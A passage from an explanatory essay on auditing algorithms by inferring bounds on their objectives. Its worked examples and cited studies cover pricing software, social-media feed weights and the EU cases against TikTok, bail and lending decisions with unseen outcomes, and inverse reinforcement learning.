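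One reason for the requirement is that a remedy is hard to design. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for prices that firms set in light of their competitors' likely reactions. He asked how a court could order a firm to ignore those reactions. A limit on swap regret amounts to such an order. Hartline, Long and Zhang believe this is workable for software because learning programs that meet the limit already exist, whereas a court can't inspect or replace a manager's reasoning.

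The best-known American case about pricing software, the Department of Justice's 2024 suit against RealPage, rested on a more conventional theory. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords, and the department alleged that it let them "share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents". To prove this, the department would need evidence about the data landlords supplied and how the software used them, but it would not need to work out what the software was maximising or what it cost each landlord to provide an apartment.

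San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. Hartline, Wang and Zhang classify the ban as a per se rule because it applies regardless of the software's effect on rents, and they object that it also excludes software that would make the market more competitive. In their 2026 paper, they describe laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They put the federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in the same group. That bill was introduced in the Senate in January 2025 and referred to the Judiciary Committee.

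As described, the rules all depend on whether firms agreed, shared information or used a prohibited kind of software, not on an objective inferred from outcomes. A regret audit might still give a court evidence that a seller's prices made no sense at any reasonable cost unless the seller expected its rivals to respond. That alone would not establish an agreement, because software that independently keeps prices high to avoid retaliation can have the same regret as software that carries out a secret deal.

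## Social media feeds: bounding the weight placed on engagement

The dispute over social media feeds is about how much weight they give to engagement and how much to satisfaction. Engagement is what users do with a post, such as watching it, liking it or replying to it. Satisfaction is whether users say they want to see posts like it. People may linger over posts they would rather not see, so a feed that maximises engagement can serve its users badly. As with the online shop's ranking, the order of the posts limits what the weights could be.

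### What two rankings reveal

In a constructed example, a feed predicts how engaging and how satisfying each post will be, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and ranks posts by

w × engagement + (1 − w) × satisfaction.

The feed puts post A (engagement 0.8, satisfaction 0.3) above post B (0.5 and 0.6). A is ahead by 0.3 on engagement and behind by 0.3 on satisfaction, so w, the weight on engagement, is at least 0.5. The feed also puts post C (0.6 and 0.7) above post D (0.9 and 0.2). C is ahead by 0.5 on satisfaction and behind by 0.3 on engagement. That order requires 0.5 × (1 − w) ≥ 0.3w, so w is at most 0.625.

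In general, two such posts tie when w equals s/(e + s), where e is the gap in engagement and s is the gap in satisfaction. If the higher-ranked post is ahead on both, the order is consistent with every weight, so it doesn't help bound w.

Satisfaction is harder to measure than engagement because a platform has to ask users what they wanted. If each satisfaction gap may be wrong by some amount in either direction, the range for w widens:

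| Possible error in each satisfaction gap | Range for w |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 to 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.73 |

Even in the last row, the auditor can reject the claim that the feed ranks by engagement alone, but can no longer show that engagement has any weight.

### What the auditor has to know

The auditor needs to know which posts the feed could have shown. Suppose that post E (0.4 and 0.9) never appeared, and the auditor assumes that A scored higher than E. That would raise the lower bound on w to 0.6, leaving a range of 0.6 to 0.625. But the system may have removed E before scoring, perhaps because the user had already seen it. In that case the system never compared the two posts, and w could still be 0.5.

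The scores must also be the system's own predictions, because the system ranks posts before the user reacts to them. Suppose the auditor took D's engagement of 0.9 from later reactions, but the system had predicted 0.7. Placing C above D would then be consistent with any weight on engagement up to 0.83.

A mistake about the form of the score can do similar damage, as misspecification did in the airline models. If the feed adds 0.1 to the score of any post by a friend, and a friend wrote A, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Real feeds also combine many more quantities. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Each comparison then limits only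 a combination of the ten weights, so a low weight on replies might fit as well as a high one if another weight offsets the difference.

### When the auditor sees only totals

An outside auditor may know only how many views each type of post received. In a second constructed example, the feed fills the top slot on each page with either a provocative post, which is more engaging, or a considered post, which is more satisfying. For each pair of posts, there is a weight on engagement at which the two tie. The auditor knows that these tie points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and sees that provocative posts fill 60% of the slots. If the feed always had one post of each type to choose from, w is 0.6.

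But on some pages the feed may have had only one type of post available. If this happened on up to 20% of pages, w could be anywhere from 0.5 (if 20% had only provocative posts) to 0.75 (if 20% had only considered ones). If the auditor has no idea how often it happened, w could be anything from 0 to 1.

Creators make the problem worse when they learn what the feed rewards. Suppose w is 0.6, and a year later half of the pages have only provocative posts to choose from. Provocative posts now fill 80% of the slots. An auditor who assumes that the feed always had a choice would report a weight of 0.8. An auditor who allows for up to half of the pages having no choice can conclude only that w is between 0.6 and 1.

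Totals can move in the opposite direction to the weight on engagement, w. If the platform had cut w from 0.6 to 0.4 during that year, provocative posts would still have risen from 60% to 70% of the slots.

### The audit of Twitter

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Milli and colleagues collected individual users' timelines rather than relying on totals. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order.

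The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the newest-first timeline. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much each outcome varied in the newest-first timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility in political tweets to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
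| Whether users wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

These results count against the idea that Twitter ranked tweets by what users say they want. A system that accurately predicted users' answers and ranked by them would not have chosen political tweets that users wanted less than those in the newest-first timeline, but one with the same aim and poor predictions might have. The results also make it unlikely that the ranking gave much weight to reducing hostility.

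The audit results leave open whether Twitter ranked tweets by engagement alone or by a mixture of engagement and user satisfaction. Users wanted the selected tweets slightly more overall than those in a newest-first feed, but this doesn't show that Twitter gave satisfaction any weight, because people often engage with posts that they also want to see. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the ranking increased the time users spent on the platform. If the ranking raised both engagement and satisfaction, a company would have preferred it to newest-first whatever weight, from 0 to 1, it placed on engagement.

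The political tweets are more informative because satisfaction fell. As a rough illustration, suppose Twitter had to choose between two whole sets of political tweets. If the chosen set was 0.18 standard deviations higher in predicted engagement, the weight on engagement must be at least 0.5. If it was 0.54 higher, the minimum weight falls to 0.25. An auditor without Twitter's predictions can't tell which figure applies, and Milli and colleagues don't report a range for the weight. The results also can't show whether Twitter's system favoured anger for its own sake or only because angry tweets attract replies.

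The study also gives mixed evidence on whether a feed would be less divisive if it gave satisfaction more weight. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. This timeline was less angry and partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, but the share of political tweets hostile to those opponents stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without users seeing more tweets from their own side.

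Adaptation also affects the comparison with the newest-first timeline. Creators may already have learned to write what the ranking promotes, and the ranking may have influenced which accounts users follow. Both timelines would then reflect the ranking, and the difference between them would understate its long-term effect on content. Lasting effects on readers are less certain. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political polarisation after up to three months, although it could not measure changes in what creators post. The participants in their own study were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

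An auditor can learn how much control users have without knowing what the feed maximises. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) develop measures of this control in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. One of them, reachability, is how much a user can change the chance of seeing a particular item by changing their own ratings. They point out that most existing causal measures cover only one step, and extend reachability to several rounds in which the user and the system respond to each other.

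### The European case against TikTok's feed

Whether users can change their feed is also central to a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission announced its preliminary findings on 6 November 2026 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission objects that TikTok recommends more videos about subjects such as sadness or body image the more users interact with such videos.

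The Commission found that TikTok's algorithm puts viewing time above users' stated wish to see less of some content, which is a claim about the feed's objective (Qazinform, *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*). The evidence goes well beyond outcome data. Investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One official said that they "had enough information" without the exact algorithm.

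The Commission found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. This alone would not establish what the feed maximises. In a constructed example, a user taps the button on a weight-loss video, but the feed soon places another weight-loss video, with a predicted viewing score of 0.9, above a cookery video with a score of 0.5. If the system treated the tap as a rejection of the whole subject, it might score the user's stated interest at 0.1 for the new weight-loss video and 0.5 for the cookery video. The weight on viewing time would then have to be at least 0.5. But if the system applied the tap only to the first video, it might score stated interest at 0.5 for both, and the order would fit any weight.

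The Commission doesn't have to decide between these explanations, because its findings concern TikTok's assessment of the risks and its measures to reduce them. A button that fails to stop the repetition is an ineffective measure under either explanation. Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments identified some of the problems. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

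Similar patterns on other platforms have had more than one cause. Milli and colleagues note that studies found many users reaching extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, although researchers had first suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. The Commission's investigators have internal data, and they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them, as some Japanese construction firms apparently adapted to a published test.

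Internal experiments could reveal more. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show how the changes affected repetition and viewing time. To use invented numbers, if a company rejected a change that raised satisfaction by 0.02 and lowered engagement by 0.01, its weight on engagement would have to be at least two thirds. This would bound the company's priorities, which may differ from the weights in its software. The bound would not apply to a company that withholds a change only to test it, because it has not yet rejected the change.

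### Rules about the weights themselves

The remedies under discussion would make bounds on the weights more useful. According to Qazinform, the Commission suggests that TikTok could give more weight to explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. If TikTok had to give viewing time no weight, an auditor could prove a breach by showing that the lower bound on that weight is above zero.

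The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. An upper limit below 1 on the weight placed on engagement would be enough to show compliance. In the first constructed example, the feed would comply even if the satisfaction gaps were wrong by 0.3. But a feed with a weight of 0.99 would also comply, so such a rule might require little.

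Choices between feeds are also hard to interpret. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The rest may prefer the personalised feed, as TikTok could argue, or many of them may never have changed the default setting.

### Earlier findings on addictive design

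The Commission relied more on design features in its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Its evidence included documents, TikTok's answers to requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction, as quoted in PC Gamer's *EU regulators say that TikTok has an addictive design*.

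*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes addictive design as a combination of features, user data and algorithms used to maximise engagement. That description includes an objective, but a regulator can observe infinite scrolling without knowing how the feed ranks posts.

The Commission's spokesman also said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*. Heavy use may be a reason for concern, but it could result either from a feed that children find satisfying or from one that holds their attention against their wishes. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false".

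MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, based on the same kinds of features. The Commission also issued findings against TikTok that month about minors' accounts, but these concerned privacy settings more than ranking.

None of these findings had led to a fine by early December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that the Commission had by then preliminarily found breaches of the Act in 20 cases but had fined only the online shops Temu and AliExpress and the social network X. The addictive-design case against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, was still open.

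### The American trials

Design features were also central to the first American trial over social media addiction to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as KGM, said that using YouTube and Instagram from childhood had addicted her and worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm.

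Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Jurors had to disregard the content she saw, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what other people post. They didn't need to work out how either company's software weighed engagement against satisfaction, since a feed can scroll endlessly under any ranking rule.

The jury did have to consider harm to one person. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in that harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta blamed her difficult home life, and YouTube cited data showing that she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. Even a precise estimate of a feed's ranking weights would not have settled what caused her harm.

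Jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. Records of what a feed displayed can't establish what executives knew, but the jury heard testimony from the heads of Meta and Instagram. Meta and Google said they would appeal. In June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

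The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. CBS News reports that the case was about violations of state child exploitation laws, so it did not depend on the objective of Meta's feed either.

In a suit that addressed objectives more directly, most US states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to hook children and of concealing internal research on the harm. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle. Because of the settlement, the states did not have to prove at trial what Meta had designed those features to achieve.

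## Bail and lending: inferring error costs when some outcomes are never seen

The researchers who audited Twitter could show users tweets that its ranking had left out and ask whether they wanted them. An auditor of loans or bail can't do this. Nobody learns whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it, or whether a defendant detained before trial would have come to court or committed an offence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes are recorded.

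Lenders and judges can each make two kinds of error. A lender may fund a loan that defaults or refuse one the applicant would have repaid. The weights it gives these errors are part of its objective, and an auditor can try to infer them from which applicants the lender approves.

### From approvals and refusals to a cost ratio

In a constructed example, a lender's software treats a default as k times as costly as the loss of a good loan. Approving a group with default risk p makes sense only if k × p is at most 1 − p, so k is at most (1 − p)/p. Refusing the group makes sense only if k is at least (1 − p)/p. The lender approves group A, where 20% default, so k is at most 4. It refuses group B, where 30% would default, so k is at least 2.3.

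But the auditor can't get the 30% from the lender's own records, because the lender refused everyone in group B. Suppose the auditor knows only that B's risk is between 15% and 50%. If the risk is 50%, refusing B makes sense for any k of at least 1, so the range for k widens to between 1 and 4. If B's risk could be as high as 100%, the range would be 0 to 4.

The lower limit of 15% has no effect on the range. Refusing B at that risk would require k to be at least 5.7, which contradicts the approval of group A. A lender that knows the risks and applies one cost ratio would refuse B only if B's risk were at least 20%.

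The lender could narrow the range by approving some of group B at random. If it made 1,000 such loans and 300 defaulted, B's risk would be 30%, give or take about three percentage points, and k would be between about 2 and 4. The lender would bear the cost of the 300 defaults.

All these ranges assume that the software predicts risk accurately. Suppose instead that it estimates every group's odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) at twice their true value. With true risks of 20% and 30%, its decisions would then fit a cost ratio between about 1.2 and 2. An auditor who sees only decisions and outcomes can't tell whether a lender weighs defaults heavily or overestimates how likely they are.

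### When no cost ratio fits

Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for decisions that no ratio of error costs could justify. He assumes that decision-makers do the best they can by their own preferences, that their beliefs about risk are accurate on average, and that they may know things the records omit, such as something a loan officer noticed in an interview.

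A lender of this kind approves people whose risk, given everything it knows, is below a cutoff, and refuses those above it. The cutoff is 1/(1 + k), or 20% when k is 4. Averages must respect the cutoff too, so

highest default rate among approved applicants in any group ≤ cutoff ≤ lowest upper bound on the risk of refused applicants in any group.

A group here is a set of people with the same recorded characteristics, and the lender may approve some and refuse others. In the example, the cutoff lies between 20% and 50%. Rambachan proves that if the left-hand figure is no higher than the right-hand one, some combination of cost ratio and private information would explain all the decisions. Otherwise no combination would, and he calls the decisions systematic prediction mistakes. If the lender also refused a group C whose risk could not exceed 15%, the lender would fail this test, because it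 could do better by approving more of C and fewer of A.

The test requires the auditor to assume that some recorded characteristics affect the lender's predictions but not its preferences. Otherwise, the lender could apply a different cost ratio to every group, and a ratio of 6 for group C and 3 for the others would explain all its decisions. Rambachan suggests choosing these characteristics based on earlier research or on legal or social rules about what should matter, or comparing the results of several choices. The choice affects how to interpret a failure. If an auditor excludes race from preferences because the law forbids lenders to consider it, a lender may fail because it predicts badly or because it discriminates.

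The auditor also needs an upper limit on the risk of the people refused. Without one, the auditor can't rule out that the lender had perfect private information and refused only applicants who would have defaulted, so no set of decisions could fail the audit.

### What lenient judges reveal about detained defendants

Random assignment of cases can provide the upper limit. In a constructed example, a court assigns defendants to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges see the same mix of defendants. Lenient judges release 95% of the defendants of a low-risk type. Of all the defendants of that type they see, 8% are released and fail to appear. If these judges had released all of them, between 8% and 13% would have failed to appear, depending on how many of the jailed 5% would have done so.

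A strict judge releases 80% of the same type of defendants, and 6% of the total are released and fail to appear. The 20% whom this judge detains must therefore account for another 2 to 7 percentage points, which means that between 10% and 35% of them would have failed to appear if released. From the strict judge's records alone, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Now suppose this judge also releases some high-risk defendants, and 40% of them fail to appear. That rate is above the 35% limit for the jailed low-risk defendants, so no single trade-off between the two errors explains both decisions.

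Data from before a decision-maker had a choice can serve a similar purpose. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die without treatment. Doctors could know that figure from the period before the treatment existed. If they treat 50 patients, at least 40 must be among the 90, because only 10 patients would have survived without treatment. The doctors therefore treated between 44% and 56% of the patients who needed it. This assumes that the underlying risk has not changed since the earlier period. The paper uses this approach to study the allocation of the Covid drug Paxlovid, and finds racial inequity that hidden factors could not explain, even if they were as influential as important recorded ones.

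### Twenty-five judges in New York

Rambachan applied his test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in a sample of New York City bail decisions from November 2008 to November 2013. These judges decided 243,118 cases and released 73.6% of the defendants. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a University of Chicago Crime Lab paper on the same data, reports that 14.6% of those released failed to appear. With no assumption about the detained defendants, the share of all defendants who would have failed to appear if the judges had released everyone could be from 11% to 37%.

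New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so cases are assigned to judges almost at random within a given courtroom and shift. Rambachan could therefore use the most lenient fifth of judges to put bounds on the risk of the defendants each judge detained.

The recorded characteristics divided the defendants into 134,062 types, with about four cases in each, which is too few to compare. Rambachan therefore trained a model on other judges' cases to predict who would fail to appear, and sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. He then checked whether released defendants in the five riskier bands failed to appear at a higher rate than the maximum possible for detained defendants in the five safer bands. A poor model could hide a judge's inconsistencies but would not create them, because a consistent judge satisfies the inequalities however the auditor groups the cases.

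| Characteristics that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed, out of 25 | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 | 8 |

The correction is needed because, in 25 separate tests, one or two consistent judges might fail by chance. It limits the chance of any false failure to 5%. Letting another characteristic affect preferences should make decisions easier to justify, yet the numbers are highest in the last row. This is probably because Rambachan rebuilt the risk bands for each version, so the tests did not compare the same groups.

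In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Rambachan (2024) also reports that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. In the earlier draft, that figure refers to five of the 25 busiest judges, not to all 265 in the sample.

The mistakes were concentrated at the extremes of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig found that every judge passed when they tested only the six middle risk bands. For the median judge among those who failed before the correction, they would have had to set aside about 31% of cases to make the rest consistent, even if race and age could affect the judge's preferences.

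The strict judge in the constructed example shows how an auditor can tell what kind of mistake a judge is making. This judge acts as if wrongly releasing someone is at least 1.9 times as bad as wrongly detaining someone when defendants are low-risk, but at most 1.5 times as bad when they are high-risk. If the judge's actual trade-off is the same for both groups, the judge must be underestimating the difference in risk between them. The New York estimates showed this kind of underreaction wherever they were precise enough to show a direction.

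Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. Replacing them only in the extreme bands did at least as well as the judges in the worst case, and up to 20% better on a combined measure of missed court dates and detentions. Replacing them in every case could make the worst case up to 25% worse, depending on how society weighs the two errors.

### Mistaken beliefs or mistaken assumptions

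The strict judge might also have accurate beliefs and apply different trade-offs to the two types of defendant. A failed test rejects the joint hypothesis that the judge's beliefs are accurate and that the auditor has correctly identified which characteristics affect the judge's preferences, but it can't show which part is false.

Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and try to relax the assumption about preferences. They report all four versions in the table and place no limits on what a judge may have learned in the courtroom. They also consider preferences that depend on unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's family circumstances. Such facts would threaten the conclusion only if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them, or did the opposite of both. For example, a single parent might find it harder to attend a hearing, and a judge might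 also hesitate to jail them.

New York asked the judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, but they may also have been trying to prevent crime, which could lead them to detain someone who would reliably come to court. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, at least 64% of the 25 judges failed. When they treated missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, at least 20% did.

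These checks make a simple difference in preferences a less likely explanation, but none of the four versions lets a judge be more lenient with women, even though the records include each defendant's sex. Women made up 19.7% of the defendants whom the 25 judges released and 10.6% of those they detained, which could reflect lower risk, leniency or both. The results may not apply to current practice, because New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

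### Credit scores at an Australian bank

Missing outcomes also make it hard to judge how well a prediction model works. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses data on 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a credit score on the funded loans and asked how accurate it would be for all applicants.

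The paper compares funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded characteristics. It assumes that the unfunded ones were at least as likely to default, and at most Γ times as likely. If Γ is 1, there are no hidden differences, and the score's average error is 0.143. If Γ is 2, the error is between 0.138 and 0.182. The paper calls this figure the mean square error, but with so few defaults it looks more like the root mean square error. Taking a square root would not change which of two groups has the larger error.

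The researchers then divided applicants at the median income. They also measured the probability that the score rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random applicant who repays. A probability of 0.5 means the score ranks applicants no better than chance.

| Measure | Below-median income | Above-median income |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, Γ = 1 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Ranking accuracy, Γ = 1 | 0.616 | 0.603 |
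| Ranking accuracy, Γ = 1.25 | 0.581 to 0.654 | 0.567 to 0.653 |

By the first measure, the score is clearly less accurate for poorer applicants, and this conclusion holds until Γ reaches 1.69. Above that, the ranges for the two groups overlap, so the auditor can no longer tell whether there is a gap. By the second measure, the score does slightly better for poorer applicants if there are no hidden differences, but the ranges overlap almost completely when Γ is 1.25. The measures can disagree because average error tends to be larger in a group where defaults are more common, even if the score ranks its members equally well.

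The assumption about hidden differences can also affect who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that predicts the highest default risk consistent with a Γ of 2. If a bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

These are bounds on a model's performance, and they don't reveal the bank's objective. Two lenders could use the same score even if one treats a default as twice as costly as a lost good loan and the other treats it as ten times as costly, because each lender expresses that trade-off in the cutoff it applies to the score. A larger error for poorer applicants also doesn't show that the bank cares less about them, since their records may contain less useful information.

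To bound the cost ratio, an auditor would need both the bank's decisions and limits on applicants' risk of default. Suppose 20% of approved applicants of one type default, and refused applicants with the same records are at most 1.5 times as likely to do so. At most 30% of the refused applicants would then default, and the cost ratio is again between 2.3 and 4. If refused applicants could be up to twice as likely to default, the range would be 1.5 to 4. The study's funding data would not support this calculation, because an application also counts as unfunded if the bank approved it but the applicant turned down the offer.

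## Reinforcement-learning agents: compatible rewards and predictable actions

A lender decides about each applicant once, so an auditor can weigh one possible error against the other. A warehouse robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the choices it has next. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to maximize its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain an agent's actions.

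### The feasible reward set

In a constructed example, an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a reward one step away at 90% of the same reward now. Given a choice between item X now and item Y one step later, it takes X, so X is worth at least 0.9 times as much as Y. Given a choice between Y now and X one step later, it takes Y, so Y is worth at least 0.9 times as much as X. The value of X is therefore between 0.9 and about 1.11 times that of Y. A choice between X and Y at the same moment would rule out the part of this range either above or below 1.

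A reward function assigns a reward to every step the agent could take, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which no other policy would earn more than the observed one. Metelli and co-authors proposed this set in 2021. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, write the condition as

J*(r) − J(π, r) = 0,

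where J(π, r) is the total reward that the observed policy π can expect under the reward function r, and J*(r) is the most that any policy could expect. For an agent that chooses imperfectly, they let the difference lie between two known limits. In the example, if Y is worth 1 and the agent may give up as much as 0.05 in each choice, the value of X lies between 0.85 and 1.17. Allowing for regret widened the range for an advertiser's value per click in the same way.

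The set of compatible rewards always includes a reward of zero for every step, because every policy does equally well under it. The range for X and Y therefore also depends on assuming that at least one of the items is worth having.

### What unlimited records would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function would remain if an observer had unlimited records of various kinds. Like Manski and Tamer, they describe the set of possibilities that remain instead of adding assumptions until only one is left.

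Some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour because the added rewards and penalties cancel out. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a bonus of 9 for entering a room, loses 1 for each further step it spends there and loses 10 for leaving. If it leaves at the next step, the penalty of 10 is discounted to 9, which cancels the bonus. The total is also zero for longer stays. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would without these changes, although someone who read its reward function might conclude that entering the room is one of its goals.

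Other changes alter how an action's reward depends on its result. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewards of 4 and 6 average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10, so an agent that maximises its average reward will treat the two cases alike.

Skalse and colleagues show how much each kind of record leaves undetermined:

| Unlimited records | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Actions of an agent that always chooses the best | Any reward function that makes the same actions best |
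| Actions of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Payments that cancel out, and how an action's reward depends on its result |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Perfect comparisons of the same stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and sign |

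An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than a perfect one. Many researchers assume that an agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1 and β is 1, the agent chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An observer who knows β can work out from these frequencies that the values are one unit apart. A perfect agent would always choose the first action, so the observer would learn nothing about the order of the other two.

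The same reasoning explains why noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. If a person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another 99% of the time, the difference in value is probably large, but a person who never makes mistakes gives the same answer however large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

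Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. With most kinds of record, a developer who wants to train a robot to do the same job in the same place can use any compatible reward function. Perfect comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain results. An auditor who wants to know why the agent behaves as it does can't use just any compatible function, because two of them may describe very different aims.

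According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds of record from a single environment have similar gaps, so combining records from several environments is more promising.

### Changes in the environment

A reward function that fits an agent's past conduct may fail to predict its conduct elsewhere. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 3 and an action with two equally likely results. The action is worth 5 on average whether its results carry rewards of 4 and 6 or of 0 and 10, so the agent prefers it under either reward function. If the environment changes and the first result becomes 90% likely, the action is worth 4.2 under the first reward function and the agent still takes it, but under the second it is worth only 1 and the agent takes the certain 3.

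Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be extreme. If an action's results become more or less likely than they were during learning, then for any average value one chooses, some reward function fits the old records perfectly and gives the action that value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the result of an action. An auditor who can justify assuming that rewards depend only on the situation and the action taken avoids this particular problem.

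A change in the discount factor is just as troublesome. Suppose we multiply the payments for the room by 1,000, so that the agent gets a bonus of 9,000 for entering and a charge of 10,000 for leaving at the next step. These still cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.95, the charge is worth 9,500 on entry, so the agent would avoid the room unless it had a very strong reason to enter. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can put two reward functions that fit the same records at the maximum distance, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

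A trading program's rivals are part of its environment, so a reward function inferred from its behavior last year may predict its actions poorly once those rivals have adapted.

### Wrong assumptions about rationality

Every method of inferring rewards assumes something about how well the agent chooses. As in the airline models, a false assumption can leave the auditor confident in a wrong answer. In the X and Y example, suppose the agent's discount factor is really 0.8 and X is worth 0.82 times as much as Y. The agent would make the same two choices, so the auditor would still report a range of 0.9 to 1.11, which excludes the true value.

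Skalse and Abate show that if an auditor correctly assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational but uses the wrong value for β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. Any other error about the agent's behaviour can make this ranking wrong. If the auditor needs to know only which policies are best, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for any agent that sometimes tries every action and tries the best one most often.

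An auditor who assumes that an agent always chooses the best action cannot treat any of its actions as a mistake. If the agent takes X nine times in ten and Y once, the auditor must conclude that X and Y are equally good, even though the agent may have chosen Y by mistake.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards. Typical errors may be smaller, since the paper's results only concern what can happen. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which confirmed that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors and that better models reduce them.

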